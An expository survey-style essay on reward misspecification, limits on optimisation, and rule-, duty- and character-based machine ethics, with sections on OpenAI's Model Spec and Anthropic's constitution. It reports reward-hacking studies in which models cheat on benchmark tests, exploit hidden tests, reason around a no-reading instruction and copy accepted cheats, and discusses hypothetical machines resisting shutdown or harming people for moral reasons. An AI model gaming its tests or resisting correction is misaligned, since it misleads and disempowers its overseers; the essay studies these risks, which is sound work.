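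The remaining difficulty is getting the machine to group histories as people would. A history in which everyone has electricity belongs in a different group from one in which the machine has altered the sensors to report that they do. The second theorem assumes that the machine already knows the correct groups, so it does not establish how much information a machine needs if it generalises well but imperfectly from human judgements. A function can fit every answer a person gives and still generalise wrongly, as happened with the woman's answers in the migraine example.

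The theorem also assumes that the true rewards are independent of what is attainable. This is doubtful, because people have spent centuries arranging their surroundings to keep things they value within easy reach. Finally, it assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the machine learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues propose relaxing this last assumption by letting the machine ask questions and receive corrections as it goes along. They also note that companies usually train a system for a limited time and then stop changing it, so the finished system is not explicitly maximising anything.

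### Counting the act as part of the outcome

A designer could try to escape the theorem by counting the machine's own acts as part of the outcome, as consequentializers do with moral theories. The reward would still be a function of the outcome, more broadly defined, but the theorem's assumptions may no longer hold.

Suppose every history in which the machine immediately switches itself off gets the same safe score, and every other history gets zero. The machine can always switch itself off, so the attainability of that group of histories is 1, and the minimum information falls from 4 million bits to about 4. This objective is safe but useless, because it rewards only switching off. Marklund and colleagues point out that consequentialist objectives are promising because a designer can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. To get that benefit, the designer has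 to reward the results of acts other than switching off, and the original difficulty returns for every act the objective allows.

A list of forbidden acts is a possible compromise, and it works best if the penalty is agent-relative. A machine penalised whenever anybody kills has a reason to take control of everybody, but one penalised only for its own killings can avoid the penalty by not killing. The designer must still describe the forbidden acts well enough for the machine to recognise them. Muehlhauser and Helm doubted that anyone could do this for "harm", because defining it as pain, for example, leads back to the problems with pleasure. The list would also leave gaps, since nobody would think to forbid changing a safety limit, which is a normal part of the grid agent's job. A list therefore helps most against wrongs that people can recognise from the act itself, such as shooting someone,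 and least against harm that builds up through many innocent-looking steps.

### Models that game their tests

Current models sometimes exploit faulty proxies, but how often depends heavily on the test. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which sets long engineering tasks, found attempts to cheat in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) across fourteen models. In one trial, a model tried to guess the random seeds behind the hidden answers by brute force. No attempt to tamper with the grading raised a score.

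*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) made cheating easier, because models could find the hidden tests and sometimes the solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited this in 15.9% of tasks with the first of four prompts, in 5.7% with the second, and in none with the last two. The last prompt told models not to read the folder containing the tests. On one task, another model, GLM-5.2, reasoned that this instruction prohibited reading the files but perhaps not running them. This is close to the literal reading of instructions that Muehlhauser and Helm feared.

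Training also seems to matter. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. We would expect this if stronger optimisation makes reward hacking more likely, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and the survey warns against pooling rates from different tests.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among agents. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The results below are mostly for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

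| Situation | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat with the label "accepted" | 94% |
| Saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| New problem, after seeing an accepted cheat on the last one | 70% |
| New problem, after seeing no teammates' work on the last one | 32% |

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so these figures measure how cheating spreads more than how often it begins.

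Inability to cheat does not fully explain the agents' restraint. Vaid told some agents working alone that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, but did not show them how to cheat. Of these, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 who did not get the message. Since the message did not include instructions, the agents who cheated after getting it must already have been able to write the cheat. The message could have worked as permission, as Vaid suggests, but the agents also learned from it that cheating would succeed. An agent that maximises acceptance would respond to that information, and so would one that follows whatever rules the group seems to enforce.

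### Limiting how hard a machine optimises

If strong optimisation turns a small mistake into a large one, weaker optimisation might reduce the harm and keep most of the benefit. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation, which starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The machine ranks these actions by its objective and picks one at random from, say, the top 10%, in proportion to those weights.

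This limits how much harm a mistake in the objective can do. A machine that chooses from the top 10% is at most ten times as likely as the person to take any given action, so the harm it can be expected to do is at most ten times the person's. For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times. If a person would do something disastrous once in a million decisions, the 1% version would do it at most once in 10,000, even if its objective ranked the disaster first.

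*when to use quantilization* explains that quantilisation rests on the assumption that designers may forget to penalise some possible failures, but should not forget the ones they often commit themselves. A machine that aims only for a good enough result might get it by building another machine that maximises. A quantiliser would rarely do this, because people rarely do.

The protection applies to each decision separately, so the risk builds up over many decisions. The machine with a one-in-10,000 risk would have about a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent decisions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that the method depends strongly on the base distribution and does badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions already tend to have very good or very bad results.

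A more common method is to train a system to maximise

expected reward − β × divergence

where the divergence measures how far the system's behaviour has moved from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. Outputs that the reference model would almost never produce are expensive. An equivalent description is that the system multiplies the reference probability of each output by e^(λ × score) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here λ is 1/β, so a larger λ means stronger optimisation.

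The table applies both methods to the outputs A, B and C from the example above.

| Method | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.74 |
| Quantiliser, top 50% | 0.88 |
| Quantiliser, top 10% | 0.80 |
| Quantiliser, top 2% | 0.40 |
| Reference policy, λ = 20 | 0.86 |
| Reference policy, λ = 200 | 0.55 |
| Full maximisation | 0.40 |

Marklund and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' law. There is some proxy and some positive λ with which the machine does better than the contemporary value, however few bits the designer can supply. The main condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The law guarantees that a good setting exists, but not that the designer can identify it or that the benefit will be large. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that designers cannot find the breaking point in advance,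 and infers that they need a principled limit on optimisation. Setting the limit too low can also hurt performance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that a system that has to stay close to a poor reference policy will perform poorly too.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that even a strict divergence penalty can fail, depending on how common very large errors in the proxy are. If the proxy overrates some outputs by an amount *t*, a system can raise its average reward by 10 by producing them in only 10/*t* of cases. The table compares the resulting divergence when the reference policy produces such outputs with probability 1/*t*² and with probability e^(−*t*).

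| Size of error (*t*) | New frequency | Divergence if originally 1/*t*² | Divergence if originally e^(−*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10 |

When errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, as in the 1/*t*² case, the system can gain the same reward for almost no penalty by exploiting larger and rarer errors. Its proxy reward can grow without limit while its outputs get no better. If the errors are light-tailed, like e^(−*t*), and unrelated to true quality, relaxing the penalty improves the outputs.

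Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They warned that real errors are probably related to quality, and that future reward models might be heavy-tailed. Designers can prevent this failure by capping the reward, but a capped proxy can still rank the wrong output first, as it does with C.

### From human judgement to machine risk

Continuity bears on these dangers in two ways, depending on whether it is true.

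If people are weak maximisers, their restraint may come from limited power. A man who wants everyone to hear his favourite song will settle for playing it loudly because he cannot do much more. A machine with a similar objective and far more power would have no reason to stop there, so human moderation would be poor evidence of how it would behave.

This argument depends on the mechanism claim, or something close to it, because it works only if people actually pursue high scores. Muehlhauser and Helm cite some support from neuroscience, where researchers have found neurons in primates whose firing rates encode the expected value of possible actions. In some situations the animal takes the action with the highest value, but in others it takes the first to reach a certain level, which is less like maximising.

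The argument also requires that people hold back because they are weak, not because they value restraint. The war dilemma counts against this, because most respondents chose compromises although either extreme would have been just as easy. More power would not remove that preference for balance. But the respondents' power was imaginary, and people may behave differently when it is real.

Finally, the machine's objective must differ from what people want, or serve only some of them. If a machine maximised exactly what everybody valued, the result would be best by their own standards, however strange it looked. The main dangers to weak maximisers are therefore errors in copying their values and a machine that pursues one group's values at everyone else's expense.

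Muehlhauser and Helm's proposal for finding human values could introduce an error of this kind. They suggest that each person may have a "hidden" utility function in the brain's model-based system, which plans ahead, and that habits and reflexes obscure this function by interfering with choices. They recommend trying to extract the hidden function and discard the rest. But on Crockett's account, habits and reflexes are what make people recoil from pushing a man off a footbridge. An objective without them might be more consistent, but it would lack some of what stops people from doing such things.

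If continuity is false, people keep some prohibitions whatever the total, leave some options unranked and are often content with less than the best. A machine that scored their values and maximised the total would then depart from human judgement, even if each score looked reasonable. Bostrom thinks humans may also lack a top goal, so his argument that a machine would protect its goal need not apply to them. A woman who cares about her garden, her children and her work can change her mind about which matters most, whereas a paperclip maximiser would score any change to its goal as a loss.

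This departure is dangerous only if it affects what the machine does. If the as-if claim is true, a function with enough terms could give the same verdicts as people, including their prohibitions, and maximising it would do no harm. The machine must also really maximise. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment gives some reason to doubt that present language models do, because their rankings of outcomes made almost no difference to how well they worked. Finally, the departure must matter in the situations the machine faces. A route planner that always finds the shortest drive is not dangerous, even though a person would take the first reasonable road.

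If people leave some outcomes unranked, Marklund and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes the designer has a true reward for every outcome. No amount of information could then make a complete ranking accurate. A designer could still specify which outcomes nearly everyone considers terrible, and a machine that reliably avoided those might be safe without ranking the others correctly.

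People may maximise something that includes their restraint, and a machine might be able to learn it, so the two arguments together do not show that a powerful maximiser is dangerous whether continuity is true or false. But a machine learns about restraint from the choices people have faced, and few people have ever had the power to do anything extreme. The strongest optimisation is therefore likely to lead to the options about which human choices provide the least evidence.

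## Machines guided by rules, duties or character

If maximising a wrong objective is dangerous, and good human judgement does not always maximise, one response is to stop giving machines an outcome to maximise. A machine could instead check its acts against rules, keep track of its duties, or learn something like a good character. D’Alessandro explains that deontology looks especially promising because it is popular with moral philosophers, logicians have developed formal systems for reasoning about obligation, and many deontological theories include strong principles against harming people.

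### Testing a plan of action

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, proposed a method that combines logic with machine learning. They objected to machines that learn morality only by observing people, because people's behaviour does not show how they ought to behave. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist messages after Twitter users sent it such messages. Their method uses machine learning to supply the facts needed to apply principles provided by philosophers.

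The machine's rules are action plans of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Each plan has to pass three tests.

The generalisation test asks whether everyone with the same reasons could act in the same way without undermining those reasons. Suppose a man steals a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone stole for those reasons, shops would lock up their watches and he could not get away with it, so his plan fails. In symbols, a plan passes if

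◇ₐ P(∀*x*(C(*x*) ⇒ₓ A(*x*)) ∧ C(*a*) ∧ A(*a*))

Here C stands for the reasons and A for the act. The arrow means that agent *x* takes the reasons to justify the act, P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "agent *a* can rationally believe that". The whole formula means that *a* can rationally believe it possible for everyone to adopt the plan while *a*'s reasons still apply and *a* acts on them.

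Whether the formula is true depends on facts that a machine could learn from surveys, such as how shopkeepers would respond to widespread theft. In another example, an ambulance uses its siren even on routine trips to arrive sooner. If the data suggest that drivers would ignore sirens once every ambulance did this, the plan fails.

The autonomy test requires a plan to be consistent with other people's ethical plans, unless they have given informed consent. Two plans are consistent if both acts can happen, or if the reasons for them can never apply at the same time. Suppose a woman plans to cross the road if no cars are coming, and a man pulls her back from a car she hasn't noticed. Her plan applied only if no cars were coming and his only if one was, so the plans are consistent and his use of force did not violate her autonomy.

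Kim and colleagues keep maximisation but apply it only to plans that pass the other two tests. The utility test then selects the plan with the greatest expected welfare. For example, whether a self-driving car should push into traffic without waiting for a gap depends partly on whether local drivers expect it.

They apply the tests to a driver who sees a pedestrian run into the road while another car is following closely. Braking may or may not cause a collision, so the driver can rationally believe that it is consistent with the plans of the person behind. Failing to brake is inconsistent with the pedestrian's plans. Only braking passes the autonomy test, so the driver should brake, and reaching this conclusion doesn't require calculating utility.

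That answer seems right, but the test would also permit braking if the vehicle behind were a bus with forty passengers and braking had a 90% chance of killing them all. A crash would still not be certain, and the test permits almost any uncertain harm.

The results also depend on how an agent describes its reasons. John, who wants to use the new fishing hook, might reason that it will catch him more fish. If everyone acted on that reason, there would soon be no fish to catch, so his plan fails the test. But he might also rely on the fact that nobody else is using the hook. Once he uses it, that reason no longer applies to the other 19. They can all adopt his plan without using the hook, so the plan passes. Kim and colleagues require the most general reasons that the agent thinks justify the act, but John may think he is justified only because the others hold back. In that case the test permits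 him to use the hook, which most participants in the experiment thought unacceptable when the others wanted to use it too.

### Kantian objections

The generalisation and autonomy tests both derive from Immanuel Kant, but McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, argues that they leave out much of Kant's ethics. A world where nobody helps strangers is unpleasant but possible, so a policy of never helping them passes the generalisation test. Kant set a stricter requirement and condemned the policy because no one could rationally want everybody to follow it. The utility test would often require helping too, but for a different reason from Kant's.

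McDonald also describes two cases that pass all three tests but still seem wrong. In the first, people buy self-driving cars under a contract that keeps them locked inside unless their next action will benefit the greatest number of people. In the second, everyone agrees that when a crash is unavoidable, a car may veer towards a smaller number of pedestrians to save a larger number of passengers. McDonald thinks both agreements break Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, which also applies to how people treat themselves.

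The contract is the more convincing example, because the buyers have handed their future choices over to a calculation. The car case is less clear, because the car saves its passengers by changing course and would save them just as well if the pedestrians were not there. This makes it more like the switch case, which many people accept, than the footbridge case.

To apply Kant's rule, a machine would have to identify persons and detect when someone is using them merely as means. McDonald doubts that image recognition could ever be enough to identify persons, because philosophers disagree about what a person is. Peter Singer, for example, would include some animals and exclude some humans. In 2022 McDonald also doubted that machines could judge what it is rational to believe, or imagine a world in which everyone follows the same plan. Language models have since greatly weakened that doubt,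 but they cannot settle the disagreement about what a person is, however well they describe it.

A more basic objection is that no machine can be a Kantian agent, because Kant thought that moral action requires free will and respect for the moral law that comes from the agent's own reason. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, accepts this but argues that machines can follow Kant's principles without being moral agents. If banking software overpays a customer, we can judge that it has worked incorrectly without blaming it. Similarly, designers could use the universal law test to decide which plans a machine may follow. This reply is enough for someone who only wants the machine to act acceptably, but not for those who, like the critics of autonomous weapons, think that acting for the right reasons matters too.

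### A robot that learns reasons

Writing every action plan by hand would take a long time. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a simulated delivery robot that learns its duties from correction. The robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge, where it can knock people off by colliding with them. People also sometimes fall into the river and will drown unless the robot rescues them.

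1. The robot checks for morally relevant facts, such as a person in the water.
2. It applies default rules, which link each fact to an obligation. A person in the water gives it an obligation to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge gives it an obligation not to push.
3. If it cannot meet both obligations, it follows a priority ordering between the rules.
4. Separate parts of the system carry out the result. One can block actions that would push someone, while another has learned by reinforcement how to perform a rescue.
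5. A "moral judge", which could be a group of people affected by the robot, tells it when it has missed a reason. If it drives past a drowning person, the judge's correction adds a new rule.

This design keeps each obligation separate instead of combining them into a single reward number. When a robot breaks one duty to fulfil another, an inspector can see which duty it broke.

The robot also does not need a complete moral theory before it starts, but it can only be as good as its judge. Dargasz suggests that a robot that has learned to put rescue first is arguably reasoning soundly when it pushes one person off the bridge to rescue another. Most people who refuse to push the man in the footbridge case would presumably instruct the judge differently. A simple priority ordering also ignores numbers and probabilities, so a robot that puts rescue first would push three people off the bridge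 to reach one.

### Why a deontological machine need not be safe

D'Alessandro argues that a machine could be extremely dangerous even if designers solved these problems and it reliably followed a respectable deontological theory. The argument starts from the harm-benefit asymmetry, the much greater weight that moderate deontologists give to harming than to benefiting.

The trouble begins when we apply the asymmetry to having children.

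1. Anyone who is born will experience both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The benefits of being born are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. Having children is therefore wrong.

If harms count ten times as much as benefits, and a typical life contains 80 units of pleasure and 20 of pain, the score for creating that life is 80 − 10 × 20 = −120, even though the person living it might be very glad to exist. This weighting would support anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong. David Benatar, its best-known defender, argued that most lives are very bad, but the argument from weighting needs only the much weaker claim that the good in most lives is less than ten times the bad.

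Deontologists can reject the second step, because we usually harm people by making them worse off than they would have been, and the child would otherwise not have existed. They can also restrict the third step to cases where one person suffers and another benefits, since parents may let a doctor give their baby a painful injection even though the baby cannot consent. An anti-natalist will answer that the injection prevents a greater harm, whereas nobody would have suffered from not being born. The argument is far from proven, but quite a few philosophers accept its conclusion, and a machine might accept it too.

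Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill's paralysis argument leads to an even stranger conclusion. A woman who drives to the shops slightly delays other drivers, which changes when some couples conceive and therefore which children are born. Her drive therefore helps cause everything those children and their descendants suffer. If she stays at home, other people will be born and suffer instead, but she will only have allowed their suffering. Deontologists usually think that causing harm is worse than allowing it. Together with the harm-benefit asymmetry, this seems to require her to do as little as possible.

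Mogensen and MacAskill wanted deontologists either to change their principles or to accept a strong duty to improve the distant future. They did not want people to stay at home. The philosopher Charlotte Unruh replied in 2023 that causing harm is no worse than allowing it when the act, judged beforehand, does not increase anyone's risk of harm. The drive to the shops changes who will be hurt, but nobody can identify a person whose prospects it made worse. D'Alessandro thinks this is the right answer to the paralysis argument. It less clearly answers anti-natalism, because it is hard to say whether being born increases the risk to a person who would otherwise have had no prospects.

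### The machine's own future acts

An anti-natalist machine might simply refuse to help anyone have children. D'Alessandro agrees that it presumably would not kill everyone to prevent births if its constraints were agent-relative.

But the machine may also have to consider what it will do later. It might expect people to use it to settle other galaxies or create digital minds, which could bring 10²³ or more new beings into existence. If it follows the rule, recommended by some deontologists, of committing as few wrongs as possible over its whole existence, it would do better to disable 10 billion people now than to be used in this way.

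A scoring rule would rule this out if it applied the special penalty only to wrongs the machine commits now, as in the third row of the earlier table on killing. The machine could also avoid the future wrongs by switching itself off. D'Alessandro replies that designers might have removed that option after earlier systems kept switching themselves off. People would probably also replace a machine that refused to work, and the original machine might consider itself responsible for what its replacement did.

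Neither remedy prevents a machine from persuading people. A machine forbidden to harm anyone could still prefer a world in which fewer people do wrong, and argue for anti-natalism. If it were persuasive enough, it might need to convince only a small group of leaders. D'Alessandro thinks that human extinction would be a tragedy even if people agreed to it under this kind of pressure.

### Contractualism and not counting numbers

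Contractualism may not be safer, even though few people would agree to a principle that required their extinction. In Scanlon's version, only reasonable objections count, and a machine certain of anti-natalism might treat every objection as unreasonable. Some contractualists and defenders of rights also argue that nobody may seriously harm people without their consent, and nobody can consent to being born. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who examined extinction from Scanlon's point of view, found no obvious moral objection to it if it was voluntary.

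Views that rule out adding up harms have a more direct problem. A machine that followed Taurek and tossed a coin between losing half of humanity and losing all of it would choose extinction half the time. A lottery weighted by the number of lives at stake would still result in extinction one time in three.

This objection doesn't apply to limited aggregation, which weighs deaths against deaths. Its safety depends on what other principles a designer combines it with. Moderate deontology and contractualism might also be modified to meet the objections to them. For example, a designer could count harms only twice as heavily as benefits, which would raise the score of the typical life described above to 80 − 2 × 20 = 40. D'Alessandro answers that the closer harms and benefits come to equal weight, the more the theory resembles consequentialism. Adding absolute safety rules brings back the difficulties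 that prohibitions have with risk.

### Safety before morality

D'Alessandro concludes that when a machine's moral principles conflict with human safety and the stakes are catastrophic, designers should put safety first. Unlike extinction, most safety measures are reversible. People also cannot be sure that a machine is following the right morality. Its designers must have chosen correct principles and instilled them reliably, and the machine must apply them correctly and approximate well when it cannot find an exact answer. If each of these four conditions has an independent 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is only about 66%.

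The other reasons are more philosophical. What is morally best may not be best overall, since people can have good non-moral reasons for wanting humanity to continue. There may also be no moral truths, in which case we would still have self-interested reasons to survive. Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought loyalty to humanity would make it right to resist them.

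The argument from uncertainty is the most widely acceptable of these, because even someone who would obey a perfectly moral machine has reason to check whether a given machine is perfectly moral.

D'Alessandro's dangerous scenarios assume that a machine follows its principles whatever they recommend. Most people would begin to doubt their moral theory if they discovered that it recommended extinction, but D'Alessandro thinks we cannot rely on a machine to do so. Language models may follow a theory less rigidly than a system of logical rules would, since they learn from people's reactions to moral theories as well as from the theories themselves. Researchers can measure how much of a theory a model adopts in training.

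### Four constitutions compared

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one language model on four moral outlooks. They started with Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful without any concern for safety. They then wrote four constitutions of ten articles each.

- The consequentialist constitution judges acts by their outcomes.
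- The deontological constitution contains categorical prohibitions and duties that depend on the agent's own commitments.
- The virtue constitution draws on Aristotle's ethics, and describes an assistant that values truth, justice and its own good judgement.
- The subordinate constitution draws on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave", and describes an assistant that takes all its ultimate goals from humans.

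For each constitution, a larger model took the unsafe model's answer to a harmful request, criticised it using the constitution's articles, and rewrote it over several rounds. When the request was for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, all four final answers were refusals. The consequentialist refusal was based on the act doing more harm than good, and the deontological one on the co-worker's dignity.

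The researchers trained each new model on 500 of these rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. For each constitution, the harmful requests covered a broad range for one model, only harassment for another, and only illegal acts for a third. The researchers then gave all twelve models 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers.

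| Constitution | Broad training | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Deontological | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequentialist | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |
| No safety training | 92.1% | | |

Every model became much safer, even with narrow training, an effect that Del Pinal and colleagues call emergent alignment. The models also became safer on topics that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. Models trained only on harassment data gave harmful answers to 32–44% of requests about chemical and biological dangers, down from 98% before training. This is a large improvement, but the rates are still too high to release these models.

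Virtue did best after broad training, but consequentialism did best when the models were trained only on harassment. Del Pinal and colleagues infer that developers should test how well a moral outlook performs in new situations as well as familiar ones.

They also asked each model whether it would endorse various moral statements. The next table gives the share of answers that agreed with each theory.

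| Model | Agrees with utilitarianism | Agrees with deontology |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 61% | 63% |
| Consequentialist, broad | 82% | 13% |
| Deontological, broad | 16% | 63% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 35% | 96% |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 60% | 94% |

Learning to refuse harmful requests for consequentialist reasons made a model sound much more like a consequentialist on questions it had not been trained on. The results for the other two constitutions were less informative. The original model already agreed with 93% of the statements about virtue, so there was little room for an increase. The broadly trained subordinate model agreed with only a third of the statements about deferring to authority, mainly because it often hedged.

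These tests measure what the models say. The training answers were full of phrases about outcomes or inviolable dignity, so the models may have learned a theory's vocabulary without learning to make the choices it requires. HarmBench cannot settle this, because a model following any of the four outlooks would refuse nearly every request in it. To find out whether the deontological model observes constraints, researchers would have to give it decisions in which breaking one leads to a better outcome.

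The safety rankings are also hard to attribute to the theories. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote one constitution per theory and trained one small model per condition. The virtue constitution also gives direct advice to an AI assistant, such as when to refuse, while the consequentialist and deontological ones mostly summarise philosophy. Differences in wording could have produced some of the variation in the results.

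HarmBench measures whether a model helps people do harm, which is only one part of safety. An assistant that defers to its user does badly on this test because the user makes the harmful request. The virtue constitution encourages the assistant to evaluate every instruction and to refuse to will its own shutdown as an act of humiliation. If the test had measured whether a model accepts correction, the subordinate model might have scored better than the virtue model.

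### OpenAI's Model Spec

Developers of the most advanced models now publish documents that combine firm limits with room for judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and its models should not pursue it independently. OpenAI has thus deliberately avoided giving its models the largest possible outcome to maximise.

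OpenAI revised its AI model guidelines on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the five values in them: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means understanding what people intend and value instead of following their instructions literally.

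According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model's work within both. The model uses judgement where it does not fully understand what they want. For example, if a woman has said she values predictable hours, a model comparing job offers for her may take this into account, as long as it tells her so and lets her correct it. The revision also added guidance on supporting human oversight and correction.

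Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, compares the two versions of the spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He finds the "red line" principles unchanged and describes the values as still deontological rules of action. OpenAI treated the sections that encouraged models to be curious and to love humanity as guidance on style, and removed them. Mowshowitz thinks this was a mistake, because loving humanity is not a matter of style. He also notes that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about deciding hard cases.

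### Anthropic's constitution

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic says it generally prefers developing good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, partly because of how training generalises. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't help the person, it might also learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

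The exception is a short list of hard constraints, which Claude does not weigh against other considerations. For example, Claude may never help anyone create weapons that could cause mass casualties, however good the argument for it seems.

The constraints Anthropic wrote for Claude avoid several problems with prohibitions. They restrict Claude's own actions and do not require it to stop other people from doing the same things. Claude must keep a constraint now even if it expects someone to retrain it later to break one, which blocks D'Alessandro's argument from future acts. Refusing to act never breaks a constraint, so Claude can always satisfy them all. The constraints apply only when Claude knows or thinks it quite likely that it would be doing something forbidden, and it uses judgement in less certain cases.

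Anthropic accepts that Claude would have to let a catastrophe happen if it could prevent it only by breaking a constraint. For now, Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even if its wider ethical views favour doing so, because imperfect training may have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing. D'Alessandro's argument for putting safety first rests on the same uncertainty.

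### Whether the training works

A well-written document has no effect unless training instils it. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the Model Spec and is exploring ways to teach them the principles behind it.

Anthropic has some evidence that teaching a model reasons helps. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes experiments on older Claude models. When the researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test using fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved a model's score on that test, but not its results in separate audits.

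The comparison suggests that examples of correct behaviour can teach a model to pass a particular test, while explanations are more likely to affect how it behaves in other situations. We would expect this if good judgement depends on understanding why a rule exists. Safety scores can also mislead, since a developer who had looked only at the test might have preferred the training that did not improve behaviour outside it.

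Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was more cautious in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Del Pinal and colleagues' models learned to refuse one kind of harmful request and then refused others. That requires much less generalization than going from giving good advice in a conversation to acting well during a long task with nobody watching, so emergent alignment does not contradict Lindsey's account.
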